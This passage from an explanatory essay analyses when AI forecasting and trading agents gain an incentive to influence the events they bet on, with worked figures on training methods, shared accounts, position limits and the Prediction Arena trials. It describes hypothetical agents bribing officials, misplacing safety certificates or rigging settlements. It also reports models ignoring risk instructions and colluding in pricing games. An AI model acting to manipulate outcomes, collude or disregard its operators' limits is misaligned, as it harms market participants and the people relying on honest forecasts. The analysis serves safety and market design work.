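Both employees at the factory have that path, because weekend work affects the opening, which affects his score and her payout. The theorem therefore gives the same answer for an AI forecaster as for an AI trader, although the forecaster stands to gain $40 and the trader perhaps $100,000. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, because it uses only the arrows and no quantities.

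A path also makes an incentive possible without guaranteeing one. A trader who holds equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts has a path but no stake in the outcome, and the same is true of a forecaster who has committed to 50%. The diagram is still useful for checking a training method, because a missing arrow removes the incentive during training at any position size.

### Training on past events

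In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on 1,028 Polymarket events that had already ended. The model forecast each event as of several earlier dates, and for each forecast it could search only for articles published by that date. Its reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used a similar setup with more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions.

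In replays like these, the agent's decision cannot affect the event. If an agent tried to speed up a factory opening that had happened six months earlier, it would waste some of its time and the recorded outcome would stay the same, even if the reward were profit on a million contracts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rely on the same fact in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, their design for a predictor with no stake in outcomes. They would train it on a fixed dataset, and they warn that using outcomes observed after deployment as a training signal would create pressure to influence the world.

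Replay is also the cheaper way to train a trader. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) that large-scale training on live prediction markets is infeasible because every exploratory trade spends real money. A developer could avoid this expense by training on live events with imaginary money. But then nobody has to sell the agent its contracts, so unless the simulation includes price impact, the agent could buy ten million at 2 cents each. The market's main limit on position size would be gone, while the real event would still determine the reward.

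Some developers reward a forecaster for matching the current market price instead of the event's outcome, so the reward does not depend on the event and the forecaster gains nothing from changing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses this target for 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that prices give more frequent feedback than outcomes but can contain traders' errors.

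During replay, the only penalty for trying to influence events is wasted time. Replay may leave an agent's existing tendencies in place. These may include human drives, which Bengio and colleagues think models plausibly learn to imitate from training on human writing.

### Training on live questions

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to predict events that had not happened yet. Every evening the system issued 500 questions about the following day, and the next evening it looked up the answers and updated the model. One question, similar to the Paris contracts, asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days, so real outcomes can work as a training signal. The agents' only tool was web search, which gave them almost no way to affect a thermometer reading.

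More powerful tools would let an agent influence the event and be rewarded for it, but the training method would still make it hard for the agent to learn that influencing the event increases its reward. Han and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at each question, here four, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a live question, all four attempts share one outcome. If one of them gets the factory open, the event has happened for the other three as well.

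None of these papers works out what this does to outcome influence, but the algebra is short. Suppose one attempt holds n contracts and the other three hold m each. The first spends c to raise the event's probability by d. Its own expected profit changes by dn − c and each of the others gains dm, so after subtracting the group's average, its credit changes by

¾ × [d(n − m) − c].

Training therefore favours the action only if n − m is greater than c/d, which is the trader's threshold from earlier applied to the difference between positions. For the action that costs $5,000 and adds 40 percentage points, the attempt that acts must hold over 12,500 more contracts than the others. If all four attempts hold 50,000 contracts, the action adds $75,000 to their combined profit, but training still discourages it because the other three get the same benefit without paying the $5,000.

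But an agent that plans to act on the event has a reason to buy more contracts. In the Kelly example, the trader who could bring about the opening bought 18,000 contracts instead of 4,000. If one attempt did this and three others were ordinary, it would get about $2,200 in extra credit for the action, after subtracting the action's $2,000 cost.

A forecaster gets much less. If one attempt raises the chance from 70% to 90% and reports 90%, its expected score improves by 0.12 points. But the higher chance also improves the expected scores of the three attempts that reported 70%, by 0.08 each. The attempt that acted therefore scores only 0.04 higher than the others, and only 0.03 above the average of all four.

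Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average does not change the expected direction of training, but their proof assumes that the outcome does not depend on the reports the model samples. This assumption holds in a replay, but it fails once the model can change the event and adjust its report to match.

Other methods offer less protection. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also tried ReMax. Their version subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. If that estimate did not account for the agent's action, the action would be credited with its full benefit. With 50,000 contracts, that is $15,000 after costs, even if every other attempt held just as many. ReMax produced the most accurate forecasts in their main comparison, which used resolved questions, so a developer could easily choose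 it for its accuracy.

Chance makes it harder for an agent to learn that acting on the event raises profit, whatever the training method. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes outcome rewards as delayed and noisy, and warns that they may reinforce shortcuts. Telling a 90% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence takes about 30 separate events with the action and 30 without. For a rise from 70% to 71%, it takes about 17,000 of each. Larger positions don't make the difference easier to detect if they are the same size on every event, because they multiply the gain and the noise equally. The agent also has to try the action before training can reinforce it.

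### Raw profit and rescaled profit

If the reward is raw profit, a question on which the agent holds 100,000 contracts can affect training as much as a hundred questions with 1,000 contracts each. The agent then learns mostly from its largest bets, where influencing the event would also earn the most. Large positions get this extra weight because rewards are uneven across questions. Multiplying every reward by 100 would matter less, because common training software adjusts its steps to the typical size of the updates.

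The Brier score limits each question to at most one point. Turtel and colleagues note that this bound helps keep training stable when they leave rewards unscaled, and that tasks with unbounded losses lack it. A developer who trains on profit therefore has more reason to rescale rewards. Standard GRPO does this by dividing the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

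The table applies this to a case where the event happens. Each row has three cautious attempts and one bold one, and the traders paid 50 cents a contract.

| Four attempts | Reward of each cautious attempt | Reward of the bold attempt | Bold attempt minus the average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 70%, 70%, 70% and 90% | −0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 contracts each, and 5,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $1,500 | 1.73 |
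| 100,000 contracts each, and 500,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | 1.73 |

When three attempts tie and the fourth does better, the fourth's rescaled figure is 1.73, no matter how large its lead. Rescaling removes any scale that the whole group shares, so an agent with 500,000 contracts gets no larger an update than one with 5,000. But it keeps the ranking, so an attempt that bought heavily and then interfered with the event still comes first if it made the most money after costs.

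The first row gives less reason to rely on the Brier score's cap. Rescaling enlarges small differences and shrinks large ones, so a lead of 0.08 points counts as much as a lead of $200,000.

The rescaling in standard GRPO can also increase a forecaster's stake by making its reports more extreme. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of predictions were below 10% or above 90% after standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% when they left out the rescaling. Neither model had the additional safeguards they used in later runs. Ye and colleagues show that rescaling can distort forecasts in other directions too, so it will not always raise the stake.

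### Selection between agents

Developers also choose between whole agents, and this selection can reward influence that ordinary training does not. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best guess for both is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other in the next round, so a bad guess now makes the next prediction easier.

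Ordinary training adjusted the learner to reduce its current error, and the learner did not learn to make its own task easier. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which used the same measure of performance but ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their own task easier had lower errors when they were compared, so the behavior often spread.

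A trading firm could do something similar without any reinforcement learning. If it runs 20 agents for a year and keeps the four with the highest profits, an agent that influenced a few events is more likely to be kept, provided it held larger positions on them than its rivals did. Luck would also account for many of the agents it keeps. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection in their design, including choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment.

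### Agents that plan

An agent may try to influence an event even if training never rewarded it for doing so. If someone tells a capable language model to maximise an account's profit, the model can look for methods that training never reinforced. It could search for a cheap contract on an event it could affect with its tools, estimate how much an action would raise the event's probability and what it would cost, buy contracts and then act. Experience with replayed events would not rule this out, because the model can distinguish them from an event that has not happened yet, such as next month's opening.

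Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Market Is the Reward* that a market's payoff rule is the reward for any agent that learns in it, so people who design contracts also design rewards for AI systems. They think markets should not list contracts that create an incentive to cause the event.

Separating the model from the trading does not necessarily remove the problem. In Wang and colleagues' system, Raven-Agent, a language model can supply the probabilities while fixed code sets each bet at a quarter of the Kelly amount. With $10,000 and a price of 50 cents, that code would spend $500 on a forecast of 60% and $2,250 on a forecast of 95%, unless one of its caps applied. It would bet the same amount whether the 95% forecast rested on evidence or on an action the model planned to take. Raven-Agent's model only gathers evidence and makes forecasts, but a version that could also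 send emails could influence some events and have bets on them placed automatically.

An agent may reject such a plan because its training leads it to refuse fraud or because its operator has told it to profit only by forecasting. Neither changes the stake, so the incentive remains, and whether the agent acts on the event depends on how reliably it follows its training and instructions. The experiments in the next section give some evidence about current agents.

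### When acting costs nothing

The Brier score's cap on the stake deters a planner, meaning a system that picks the highest-scoring option, only from actions that carry a penalty in its reward. The threshold for acting is c/d, so if an action carries no penalty, c is zero and any positive stake exceeds the threshold. Suppose an AI forecaster of this kind has reported 51% and could turn a "no" into a "yes" by sending one email. Its stake is only 0.02 points, or $2 at the factory's rate, but if the email carries no penalty, sending it scores better, so the forecaster will send it. An agent with 100,000 contracts would do the same.

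In practice, actions use time, money and permissions. An agent with a limited number of steps has to give up some research to write the email, and a forecaster will often gain more from the research. For a forecaster who reported 51%, raising the event's probability by one percentage point improves the expected score by 0.0002 points, so reading almost any useful article would be a better use of its time. The same action is worth $1,000 to the agent with 100,000 contracts, and few articles are worth that much. Position size therefore still matters when the action takes only a few minutes.

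This reply works only if the agent's reward or its own limits reflect the cost. If a profit-rewarded agent pays a $10,000 bribe from its trading account, its profit falls by $10,000, so its reward already includes the expense. A score-rewarded forecaster with access to a company's budget could spend the same $10,000 to gain a fraction of a point, because the Brier score doesn't account for spending. Its developers would have to subtract the expense from its score at some rate. At $100 per point, the bribe would lower its score by 100 points, so the forecaster would never pay it.

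The agent's reward may also leave out punishment, the main risk in the Paris case. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and a fine on its operator reduces the agent's reward only if the operator deducts the fine from the trading account before calculating profit. A fine imposed after training has ended cannot affect what the agent learned.

Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of the reward. A forecaster that can only search the web cannot send the email, however little effort it would take. But a business that wants an agent to be useful will often give it email, a budget and access to company systems. With those, an agent at the factory could misplace a safety certificate.

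### Copies that share an account

An operator with enough budget can run a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one. Suppose each copy holds 100 "yes" contracts that pay $1 each, and one copy could spend $5,000 to raise the event's probability by 40 percentage points. If each copy is rewarded for the profit on its own contracts, the action is worth $40 to that copy. If all the copies share one profit account, the action raises the value of 100,000 contracts and is worth $40,000. A shared account therefore gives each copy a reason to act for the others' benefit, which human traders with small positions have little reason to do.

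The incentive to influence the event depends on the account's net position. If half the copies of the agent bought "yes" and half bought "no", that position is zero, even though each copy would seem to have a stake.

Copies can also divide the work. In the earlier example of graduated effort, the cost rose with the square of the push, and 40 points cost $5,000. If ten copies each add 4 points and their efforts add up, each spends $50, for a total of $500. The threshold falls from 12,500 contracts to 1,250. Many real actions can't be divided this way. For example, one person has to sign a safety certificate. More copies still make such an action more likely, because only one has to come up with the plan. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 copies does is 63%.

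A shared account makes it harder for copies of an agent to learn through training to influence the event. Every copy receives the same reward, so comparing their rewards gives no credit to the one that acted. The developer would have to compare one team with another, or the same team at different times. A copy that plans does not face this difficulty if it knows the account is shared.

Chen and colleagues argue that agreement between copies of one agent should count as a single source of information. By the same reasoning, when copies share a profit account, an exchange should count their contracts as one position, even if each copy trades under a different name.

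Some of the copies might help settle contracts instead of trading them. Chen and colleagues expect AI agents to take on this role, and they warn that an operator that both trades and controls the recorded outcome could undermine truthful settlement by maximising its total reward. If one copy holds contracts on the factory and another rules on whether the ribbon-cutting counted as an opening, the copies could profit from a false ruling without a bribe or weekend work. Chen and colleagues therefore want independent adjudication, even where a single system would be cheaper.

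## What AI trading agents have been given and have done

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could predict events and bet on them. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, six models traded on Kalshi, each with $10,000 of real money and instructions to maximise profit. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Zhipu AI and xAI, and were among the most capable at the time. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its positions and a summary of its recent wins and losses, then decided what to trade. People monitored the runs but did not override individual trades.

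The instructions said a model could make money by betting on an outcome and holding the contract until it settled, or by trading on price movements and getting out earlier. For a bet on an outcome, they suggested researching the event, calculating its true probability, and buying only if the expected profit after fees was positive. These steps covered how to find the probability but didn't mention the possibility of changing it.

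### How large a stake the accounts allowed

Software outside the models stopped each agent from spending more than 15% of its account's value on any one market, so an agent with a new account could spend up to $1,500 on a market. The agents could not borrow. The cap applied to the purchase price, so it allowed a larger stake when contracts were cheaper. The table excludes fees and assumes that enough people were willing to sell.

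| Price of a contract | Largest stake for $1,500 | Largest stake for the whole $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | $1,667 | $11,111 |
| 50 cents | $3,000 | $20,000 |
| 20 cents | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| 10 cents | $15,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 cents | $75,000 | $500,000 |

An account could hold 12,500 contracts if they were priced at 12 cents or less each, and a position that size would justify spending $5,000 to raise an event's probability by 40 percentage points. But the agent could not have paid the $5,000, because it had no way to move money out of its trading account.

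The agents' positions seem to have been much smaller than the cap allowed. A pre-release version of Grok 4.20 had the largest loss on a single settled position, $927.64. If those contracts cost 50 cents each, the stake was about $1,855, and if they cost 10 cents, it was about $9,276. GPT-5.2 never lost more than $124.12 on a settled position. Many orders also failed because nobody was offering contracts at the price the agent wanted.

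A per-market cap does not fully limit a bet on an event that settles several markets at once. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) recorded 23 Kalshi contracts on Bitcoin's price on a single day in January, and Zhang and colleagues' agents could trade the same series. If each price level counted as its own market, an agent could have spent about $1,500 on each of six levels at 2 cents a contract, or $9,000 in total. A large enough rise in Bitcoin would have paid out on all six, for a total of roughly $450,000.

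### Which tools could affect an event

On Kalshi, the agents had a trading interface, web search and a notebook. From February 9 they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts and store plans for later. They could not run commands or open files, and software rejected calls to any tool not on the approved list.

Trading was the only one of these tools that did more than gather and store information. A large purchase can move a contract's price, and someone who could affect the event might react to that price. Zhang and colleagues judged that their agents' positions were too small to move prices materially.

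Weather contracts made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi. Whoever caused the suspicious temperature readings in Paris probably had to stand near the sensor, which an agent with a search engine cannot do. Some of the 29 series on offer concerned outcomes that people control, such as what Donald Trump would say. An agent with an email account could have tried to get a politician or adviser to use a particular word. Another series concerned rankings of AI models, so an agent could bet on its own developer's model, but presumably nothing it did while trading counted towards the ranking.

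### What the agents earned

All six models lost money on Kalshi.

| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled positions that won | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket, from February 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 (pre-release) | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.68% |
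| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades |

The models lost less on Polymarket, perhaps partly because they traded less there. They made 481 trades on Polymarket over a shorter period, compared with 2,916 on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the models had also chosen better markets or found better prices.

Grok 4.20 came closest to success. Its account reached $11,554.85 on February 6, a gain of about 15.5%, after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% in one session when several related positions settled against it.

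An agent that could make an event certain would have matched that peak with one trade. Spending $1,500 on contracts at 50 cents each would have earned it a profit of $1,500, or 15% of its starting money. These agents were told to maximise profit and were losing money by forecasting, so they would have had a lot to gain from influencing an event if their tools had allowed it.

Four newer models traded with simulated money for three days in March. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06%, but three days is too short to learn much from either figure. The simulated trades also went through whether or not a real trader would have taken the other side.

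Arora and Malpani told a much weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, to "Maximize profit" in a replay of four Kalshi events. Starting with $1,000 for each event, it lost $110.62 in total. A program that traded at random lost $5.13, and a simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made $66.68. The language model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random program about 6, so the model lost more mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts, despite instructions to be conservative.

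### Taking position size away from the model

The fixed code that places Raven-Agent's bets, which Wang and colleagues keep separate from the language model, first ranks the available contracts by their expected monthly return per dollar,

(p/q − 1) × 30/T,

where p is the model's probability, q is the price and T is the number of days until settlement. It keeps the top four and bets a quarter of the Kelly amount on each. Further limits apply to each trade, to all open positions together and to related contracts on the same event. The code also closes any position that has lost too much, and it stops opening new ones after a large fall in the account's value.

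This rule is much stricter than a flat cap when the model's forecast is only slightly above the market price. Suppose the account holds $10,000, a contract costs 2 cents and the model puts the probability at 4%. Raven-Agent would spend $51 on about 2,550 contracts, whereas Prediction Arena would have let the agent buy 75,000. If the forecast is 95%, however, the quarter-Kelly formula allows about $2,370 and 118,600 contracts, unless one of the other limits applies. The ranking also favours this second bet, which scores 46.5 with 30 days to go, compared with 0.2 for a forecast of 60% on a 50-cent contract. A model that could bring about an unlikely event would therefore get one of the largest positions available just by reporting its honest forecast.

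Wang and colleagues tested the code by replaying forecasts from their own Polymarket trading under five different betting rules.

| Betting rule | Trades | Total spent | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with more money where the gap is larger | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 only if the gap exceeds five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
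| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's checks and position sizes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The second row suggests that the model was often wrong when it disagreed most with the market, which made larger bets on those forecasts especially costly. Raven-Agent's own rule made $131. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary because the sample is small and they valued unresolved positions at market prices. In live trading, the system had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

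### Models trained on trading rewards

In *FLAG-TRADER*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a very small language model (135 million parameters) to trade stocks and Bitcoin. At each step the model could sell everything, do nothing or spend all its cash, so it had little control over the size of its position. Its reward was the change in its Sharpe ratio, which is average profit above a risk-free return, divided by the standard deviation of profit.

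A reward based on the Sharpe ratio can remove the effect of position size on an agent's incentive to influence an event. Suppose an agent holds n event contracts that cost 50 cents each. With a 60% chance of winning, its expected profit is $0.10 × n and the standard deviation is about $0.49 × n, so its Sharpe ratio, ignoring the risk-free return, is about 0.20 for any n. If the agent can raise the chance to 95% through an action that costs nothing, the ratio rises to about 2.07, again for any n. An agent with ten contracts therefore gains as much reward from the action as an agent with a million.

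Position size matters again once the action has a cost, because a larger position spreads the cost over more contracts. If raising the chance from 60% to 95% costs $2,000, doing so improves the Sharpe ratio only for an agent holding more than about 4,900 contracts. An agent rewarded for raw profit would need about 5,700 to benefit.

In tests on historical prices, each covering about seven months, Xiong and colleagues' model earned a higher total return than buying and holding for all five stocks and for Bitcoin. For one of the stocks, its Sharpe ratio was lower than that of buying and holding, even though its training rewarded that ratio.

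*Janus-Q* (2026) describes a trading model whose training reward includes profit, but only within a fixed range from −ρ to ρ. If ρ were equivalent to $500, an agent with 1,000 contracts bought at 50 cents would receive 500 for a win and −500 for a loss, and an agent with 100,000 contracts would receive the same. The stake in this part of the reward can never exceed 2ρ, the same kind of cap as the Brier score has. The cap applies only to the training signal, so the deployed model could still make or lose much more than ρ on a trade.

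Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that training on profit teaches a model only what it happens to try. They trained small language models in two simulated markets. In the first, the models were told an asset's value and chose how much to order, knowing that larger orders would move the price against them. One model learned to set its order size to the same number as the value in its instructions. It did the same when it traded alone, so the habit was not a response to its rival.

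In the second market, two firms set prices and one kept undercutting the other. Starting a price war would have deterred the rival and been profitable in the long run, but the language models rarely tried one and never learned to do so on their own. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the model learned to use them, though in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where it had practised. Simpler programs that tried every possible action discovered the price war without help, but slowly.

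For the same reason, a small model trained on live events might not learn to influence outcomes. But a more capable model may already know that calling a building inspector can delay an opening.

### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a forecaster on about 100,000 past questions, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic. The best version combined seven training runs and had a Brier score of 0.190 on recent questions. In a simulation, Polymarket bets based on its forecasts earned $52, a 10% return, so the bets must have cost about $520 in total.

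A model can therefore be useful for trading without being trained on profit. If an operator connects a Brier-trained forecaster to a betting account and tells it to make money, its stake grows with the account instead of being capped at one point per question, though the model is unchanged. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that nobody has tested whether the forecasting skill of another model trained with a Brier reward carries over to trading with real money.

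Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead used the logarithmic score as the reward in *Future-as-Label*. Their training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score on Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. They limited its forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so its largest stake was ln 999, or about 6.9 points.

In the same design, a separate language model read later news to determine how each past question had turned out. It never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster's arguments for its answers could not influence the ruling. The developers say they are exploring feedback from forecasts made after deployment, the kind of training signal that Bengio and colleagues warn against.

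*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training one 120-billion-parameter model under five scoring rules, without the rescaling that can weaken the Brier score's cap. Ye and colleagues reduce their model's reward if it calls a tool that the training environment does not recognise, which is a different safeguard, though probably not an intended one.

### Instructions that agents ignored

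Wang and colleagues report that the models in Prediction Arena frequently ignored the guidance about risk in their instructions. The only controls that worked were two software limits, the 15% cap and the check that an agent could afford its trades. Betting too much is much less serious than tampering with an event, and it may come from poor judgment. But the result suggests that an operator should not rely on written instructions to keep an agent's stake small.

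Collusion gives more direct evidence that agents may pursue profit at other people's expense. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Riemer and others that language models tacitly colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. But Tran and Yu found that only one of the nine untrained pricing agents they tested punished a rival for undercutting it. The others that reached cartel-like prices mostly followed crude rules that ignored the market, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. High profits and threatening notes are therefore weak evidence of what an AI trader is doing.

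Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a reward led to false settlements. A monitor collected evidence about whether companies had released datasets, and that evidence helped settle event contracts. When the monitor was paid for each report instead of for new evidence, repeated reports filled the record. The average number of wrongly settled contracts per simulated world rose from 0.80 to 2.22, out of as many as 60. The monitor had no position in the contracts, so the errors were a side effect of a badly chosen reward, not an attempt to win a bet. The 40 worlds were highly simplified, and real language models took part only in a separate set of six.

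### Experiments that ruled out influence

None of these studies reports an AI agent changing an event to profit from its position, but the agents had almost no opportunity to do so. Arora and Malpani replayed finished events, Xiong and colleagues used historical prices, and Tran and Yu generated their asset's value at random. Prediction Arena and Raven-Agent traded on live events, but their models could only search for information, make forecasts and, in Prediction Arena, place orders. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent with a large position would use email or a budget to change the outcome. A useful experiment would give agents a tool that can affect the event, vary the number of contracts they hold and count how often they use the tool.

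People who build their own trading agents may give them more freedom. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined seven published trading agents with public code. None enforced a position limit outside the language model, and two ran code written by the model on the user's computer without isolating it from the rest of the system. An agent that can run arbitrary code could send messages or use any account the computer can access. The published versions cannot place real orders until someone adds a connection for placing them, but agents that can are no longer rare. Robinhood, a US broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026.

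AI traders may also make some outcomes easier for other people to change. Wang and Saxena gave three recent models a position in a stock, then showed them a fake headline, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved the same way, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Someone holding contracts that pay if a share closes below a certain price could profit from planting such a headline. They would need to fool fewer people if more of the share's traders were AI agents.

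## Limiting the stake, the influence or the reward

A trader who can raise an event's probability by d at a cost of c has a reason to do so once she holds more than c/d contracts. An exchange can cap her position below that number, or it can refuse to list events that traders can change. The operator of an AI trader can also change how the trader's reward depends on its winnings.

### Position limits

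PredictIt limited each trader to $3,500 per market in 2025, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, and the Iowa Electronic Markets also kept positions small. Newer exchanges set a separate limit for each contract, and some of these limits are in the millions of dollars. In 2024 Kalshi announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million.

The table shows how three limits affect the action that costs $5,000 and adds 40 percentage points to the probability of the outcome. This action is profitable only for a trader with more than 12,500 contracts. The $1 million row represents the newer exchanges.

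| Limit per trader | Most contracts at 50 cents | Most contracts at 2 cents | Prices at which the action pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 spent | 7,000 | 175,000 | Below 28 cents |
| 3,500 contracts | 3,500 | 3,500 | None |
| $1 million spent | 2 million | 50 million | Any, if enough people sell |

A limit on how much a trader can spend on contracts gives the least protection where contracts are cheapest. Suppose a trader can take a $5,000 action that makes an event 95% likely. Contracts that pay $1 if the event happens start at 5 cents, and every 1,000 she buys raise the price by a cent. Without a limit, she would buy 90,000 contracts and expect to make $40,500 before paying for the action. If she can spend only $3,500 on contracts, she still gets about 21,900 and expects to make about $17,300, so the action remains worthwhile. If she can hold only 3,500 contracts, she expects to make about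 $3,100 and gives up the plan. Limiting contracts therefore seems better than limiting dollars.

Position limits in the millions will rarely stop anyone, because most markets run out of sellers first. Where there are many sellers, stakes can be very large. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket. Contracts never cost more than $1, so the bet bought at least 45 million of them, and an action that raised Trump's chances by a tenth of a percentage point would have been worth at least $45,000 to the trader.

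A tight limit also discourages research, because someone who has worked out that a price is five points too low can expect to make at most $175 from 3,500 contracts. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* nonetheless favours considering limits on trade sizes or budgets for election markets. Its evidence comes from a simulation in which wealthy traders with mistaken beliefs distorted the price but could not change who won.

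Traders can get round a limit by splitting a position. Four accounts with 3,500 contracts each are enough for the $5,000 action. A new US reporting rule should make this easier to spot. Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under a regime that starts on January 29, 2027. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) adds that the rule covers fully collateralised contracts and that some of its requirements start in July 2027 or later. Identity data can expose one person with four accounts, but it will help less when four friends agree to share the winnings.

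Linked contracts, like extra accounts, let a trader get around a position limit. If an exchange lists separate contracts on the factory opening by September 30, opening by October 15, hiring its hundredth worker and shipping its first order, a trader can hold 3,500 of each and settle all 14,000 with one safety certificate. The exchange could count the four contracts as one position, but it cannot count her shares in the company or her contracts on another exchange.

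Very cheap actions are the hardest to deter. If a trader can decide the result alone, d is close to 1 and the threshold is the cost of acting. To deter a $50 action, an exchange would have to limit her to 50 contracts, too few for the market to be of much use. Macey and Enriques mention the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who, during an earnings call, read out all the words that people had bet he would say. This took him almost no effort, so no workable limit would have removed the incentive for a trader in his place.

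### The Policy Analysis Market

In July 2003, a planned US government market collapsed within days of press reports about it, over the fear that traders might profit from violence. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding the project, called the Policy Analysis Market, to forecast developments in the Middle East such as coups and the stability of governments.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that participants would in effect have been betting on, and perhaps profiting from, events such as an attack by North Korea or the assassination of Yasser Arafat. He called this a potential "moral hazard", the usual term for a contract that rewards someone for causing harm or letting it happen. Tom Daschle, then the Senate minority leader, said the programme could give people an incentive to commit terrorism.

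Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, disputed that description. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, cite his later papers for the point that traders could not have bet on where or when terrorists would strike. Macey and Enriques say that one example presented to Congress was the likelihood of a biological attack on Israel, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's account. Perhaps the example illustrated the idea and was never a planned contract.

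The strength of Stiglitz's objection also depends on how much traders could have won. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and is certain to succeed. A trader whose contracts pay at most $100 would recover only 1% of the cost, so the market would not motivate anyone who had no other reason to attack. A million contracts paying $1 each would return 100 times the cost. Someone who already intends to attack would gain from even a small position, since they would bear the cost of the attack anyway, but $100 would hardly help to fund the next one.

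Keeping bets small does less to address Stiglitz's other worry, that traders could manipulate the price and falsely alarm or reassure officials. In an experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site, moving prices by five points. The effects were still visible 60 days later.

Macey and Enriques agree with the critics about some of the contracts but not others. They would exclude a contract on a biological attack but allow one on regime change in Iran. An ordinary trader can do very little to bring down a government, but some people who might open an account could do more.

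### Refusing to list the contract

Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to reject what they call corruption-prone event contracts. A contract is corruption-prone if someone in the market has real power, directly or through other people, over the event that decides its payout. The definition does not require proof that anyone meant to interfere.

Their model is a rule in insurance law. Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774 made a life insurance policy void if its beneficiary had no interest in the insured person's life, because such a policy was only a wager. It also limited the payout to the value of that interest. American courts also objected to policies that strangers took out, because these gave the holder a reason to want the insured person to die early. Macey and Enriques add the example of fire insurance for twice a house's value, which the law also does not allow.

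An insurable-interest rule would limit a trader's net stake in the outcome. Suppose a factory manager will lose a $1,000 bonus if her factory opens late. She can insure the bonus with 1,000 "no" contracts that each pay $1 if the opening is late. With 5,000 contracts, she would be $4,000 better off if the factory opened late than if it opened on time. The rule would let her buy at most 1,000, and someone with nothing to lose from a late opening could not buy any.

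Applied literally, the insurable interest rule would shut down prediction markets, since most traders have no interest in the event apart from their bet. It also has a gap, because courts let the holder of a valid policy sell it in good faith to someone with no interest in the insured person's life, and the buyer then gains from an early death. Event contracts are resold constantly, so checking only the first buyer would achieve little. Macey and Enriques take from the doctrine the idea that the law should refuse a dangerous contract in advance instead of waiting for someone to act on it.

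They would start with a presumption against contracts on things like a baseball player's first pitch, a phrase in a YouTube video, whether an official resigns by a certain date, or whether a website goes down. Sabotage contracts of the last kind are a particular concern, because complete outsiders may be able to cause the event. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as position limits, independent verification or a ban on certain participants. Macey and Enriques would also make exceptions in several situations:

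- Rigging would be easy to detect, as with the winner of a reality show.
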